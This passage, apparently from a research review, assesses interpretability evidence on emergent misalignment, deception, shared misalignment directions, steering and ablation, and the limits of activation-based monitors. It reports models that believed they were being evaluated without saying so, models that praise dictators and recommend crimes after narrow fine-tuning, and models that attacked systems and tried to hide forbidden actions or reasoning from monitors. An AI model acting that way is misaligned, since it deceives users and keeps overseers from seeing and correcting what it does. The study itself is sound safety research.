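Each column has a different pattern, so the two swaps together can distinguish a variable for lying from one for the belief or the model's next word. Campos and colleagues could not make this kind of distinction for code because their high-level model contained only the verdict.

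But people worry more about lies nobody asked for than about lies told on instruction. If a model would deceive its users only in some rare situation, researchers can't copy its deceptive state until it is in that situation. Imitating the situation may not work either, because a model that believes it is being tested may be in a different state than it would be in real use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

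Researchers have run interchange tests on related questions that do have right answers. Huang and colleagues did so for an instruction to show no knowledge of Harry Potter. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tests a causal model of how a language model tracks the beliefs of characters in a story. For example, if the story never mentions Bob, the right answer to a question about his beliefs is "unknown". However, a model could track the characters' beliefs perfectly while misreporting its own.

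### Directions shared between misaligned models

Researchers can obtain examples of bad behaviour by training a model to produce them. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the measured rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

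Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) whether models misaligned by different training data share an internal cause. They subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, which gives a direction. Directions from different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They also used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in others, as Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*

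These were ablation and steering experiments. For a direction $v$ of length one and an internal state $h$, the two operations are:

$$\text{ablation: } h - (v\cdot h)\,v, \qquad \text{steering: } h + \alpha v.$$

Ablation sets the model's position along $v$ to zero, and steering shifts it by an amount the researcher chooses. A swap would instead take the position from another input. If ablation reduces misbehaviour, the behaviour depends at least partly on something along $v$. If steering produces misbehaviour, pushing the model along $v$ is enough to cause it. Neither result shows that $v$ holds a variable whose value on an ordinary prompt determines what the model does.

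Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) found that the shared direction depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. The format of the data seems to matter as well as its content. When they rewrote the medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice.

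They then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. Assuming that one "misalignment direction" works in every misaligned model would therefore have led to a prediction with the wrong sign. The comparison has no random direction as a control, so part of the increase could come from disrupting the model in general.

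### Swapping attention heads between models

Haseeb and Tahir ran the experiment on misalignment that most resembles an interchange test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each model, they ranked attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's state towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

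They next replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the outputs those heads had in the original model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. If $S$ is this preference, the share of the heads' effect that the donor restores is

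$$\frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}.$$

In the financial model, $S$ averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical model's heads restored 0.070 of the 0.120 difference between the first two averages, or 58%. When the share restored is calculated for each prompt and then averaged, it ranges from 59% for this pair to 119% across the six pairs of models.

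These swaps differ from an interchange intervention because they move states between two models on the same text, and no high-level model predicts the result. They are evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment in similar ways in all three models, but not that the heads carry out any particular procedure. The evidence is also limited to nine test prompts and models with a common ancestor.

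### Forecasting where misalignment will appear

Li, Dai and colleagues predicted which prompts would draw harmful answers from a model after fine-tuning, without using any intervention. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each of 822 prompts were from its average activations on the training data. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the harmfulness of the answers. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the researchers chose the layer that gave the best correlation in each case.

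Distance no longer predicted behaviour when Li, Dai and colleagues kept the questions the same and added a few random tokens at the end. The correlations in three models were between −0.06 and −0.12. A misalignment direction extracted by the method of Soligo and colleagues did better in two of the models, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.69, but its correlation in the third was −0.06. Intervening on this direction can change behaviour, but the direction did not reliably predict how behaviour would change with the prompt. The best predictor was a direction that Li, Dai and colleagues fitted to harmfulness scores. Its correlations were 0.53 to 0.75 on the altered prompts and 0.33 to 0.42 on paraphrases, but fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model.

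A behavioural record can also give useful forecasts here. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models adopt a persona on familiar inputs, $p_{\text{in}}$, and on unfamiliar ones, $p_{\text{out}}$. When fine-tuning changes the whole model, the two rates often fit a line after a standard transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

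where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The slope for unsafe personas was steeper when fine-tuning changed only early layers than when it changed only later ones. A forecast from behaviour alone would therefore need to allow for which layers the training changed.

### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to control how a model generalizes by having it learn a task without using an unwanted concept. A researcher identifies a subspace for the concept and removes it from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning, both when the model processes the training text and when the weight updates are computed.

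Nadaf tested a similar operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a subspace found before any fine-tuning. To find it, Nadaf gave the model identical answers to read after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. Since the answers were the same, differences in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Removing it only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The subspace found in the original model therefore helped predict what would matter in training, at least in this one model.

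The operation also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf's score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero, although the score partly measures the same thing as the misalignment rate. A method that prevents a model from learning anything would also prevent emergent misalignment, so the 0.0% misalignment rate alone doesn't show that a researcher can prevent the misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour.

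Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed the comparison in *Inoculation Adapters* to avoid this problem, using training data that displayed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one case they translated the reckless sports advice into French, so that a good method would produce a model that answered in French without becoming misaligned. Across nine such set-ups, CAFT on average offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, though the margins of error were wide. This result concerns CAFT's usefulness and doesn't show whether the removed subspaces were the mechanisms of the unwanted traits, since a method can fail by removing too little or too much.

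The effect also depends on the exact intervention. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a seven-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the model learned to compensate for the steering. A researcher who had tested only removing the direction, or only steering away from it, could have been badly wrong about the other, even though the two interventions sound similar.

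Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found another case where features could control a model's behaviour but did not indicate which text would be harmful to train on. Steering single features in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did.

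### Truthfulness on new questions and after fine-tuning

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether an honesty direction taken from Llama-3.3-70B still worked after the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. After fine-tuning, the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the original direction raised the score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the steering method, and cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%.

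The steering results support the narrower conclusion that the old honesty direction can still make this model more honest on these tests. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning had not rotated the direction. If it had turned by 45 degrees, steering along the old direction would still be 71% as strong along the new one, and stronger steering could make up the difference. The honesty score also rose well above its original level, so steering did more than undo the effect of fine-tuning.

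A direction that tracks truth can also fail to make a model's answers more truthful when used for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds some directions that track truth across many kinds of statement and others that work only for one kind. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was steered with each and tested on 1,024 held-out factual questions, most of the specific directions made its answers more truthful. The general direction made them less truthful, and one specific to sycophancy reduced truthfulness even further. The paper suggests that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring, while control requires specific ones. The steering results show that some of the directions can influence truthfulness, but not that the model normally uses them to produce its answers.

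The results of steering also depend on its strength. In a pilot in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), adding a "dishonesty" direction to honest models had negligible or inconsistent effects, and the researchers had to recalibrate its strength. Stronger steering may simply disrupt the output. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) controls for this by comparing the change in the probability of correct answers with the change for random words. A direction specific to truth should affect the correct answers more.

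### How Anthropic's interpretability team uses this kind of evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how a network's parts produce its behaviour. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved hard to obtain, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move by the previous year, when Neel Nanda and colleagues described their pragmatic approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

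One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Much of this work examines what is happening in a particular case, which doesn't require a mechanism to hold in untested cases. But the team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which requires mechanisms to hold in new cases.

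In the Claude audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one of the translation tools, natural language autoencoders. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful to how the model works, so the researchers checked their audit findings by other methods. In a test of finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines. This result is more encouraging than that of Karvonen and colleagues, whose agents gained nothing from reading activations, but those agents had a different task, which was to predict the effects of changing a prompt.

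Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misaligned behaviour.
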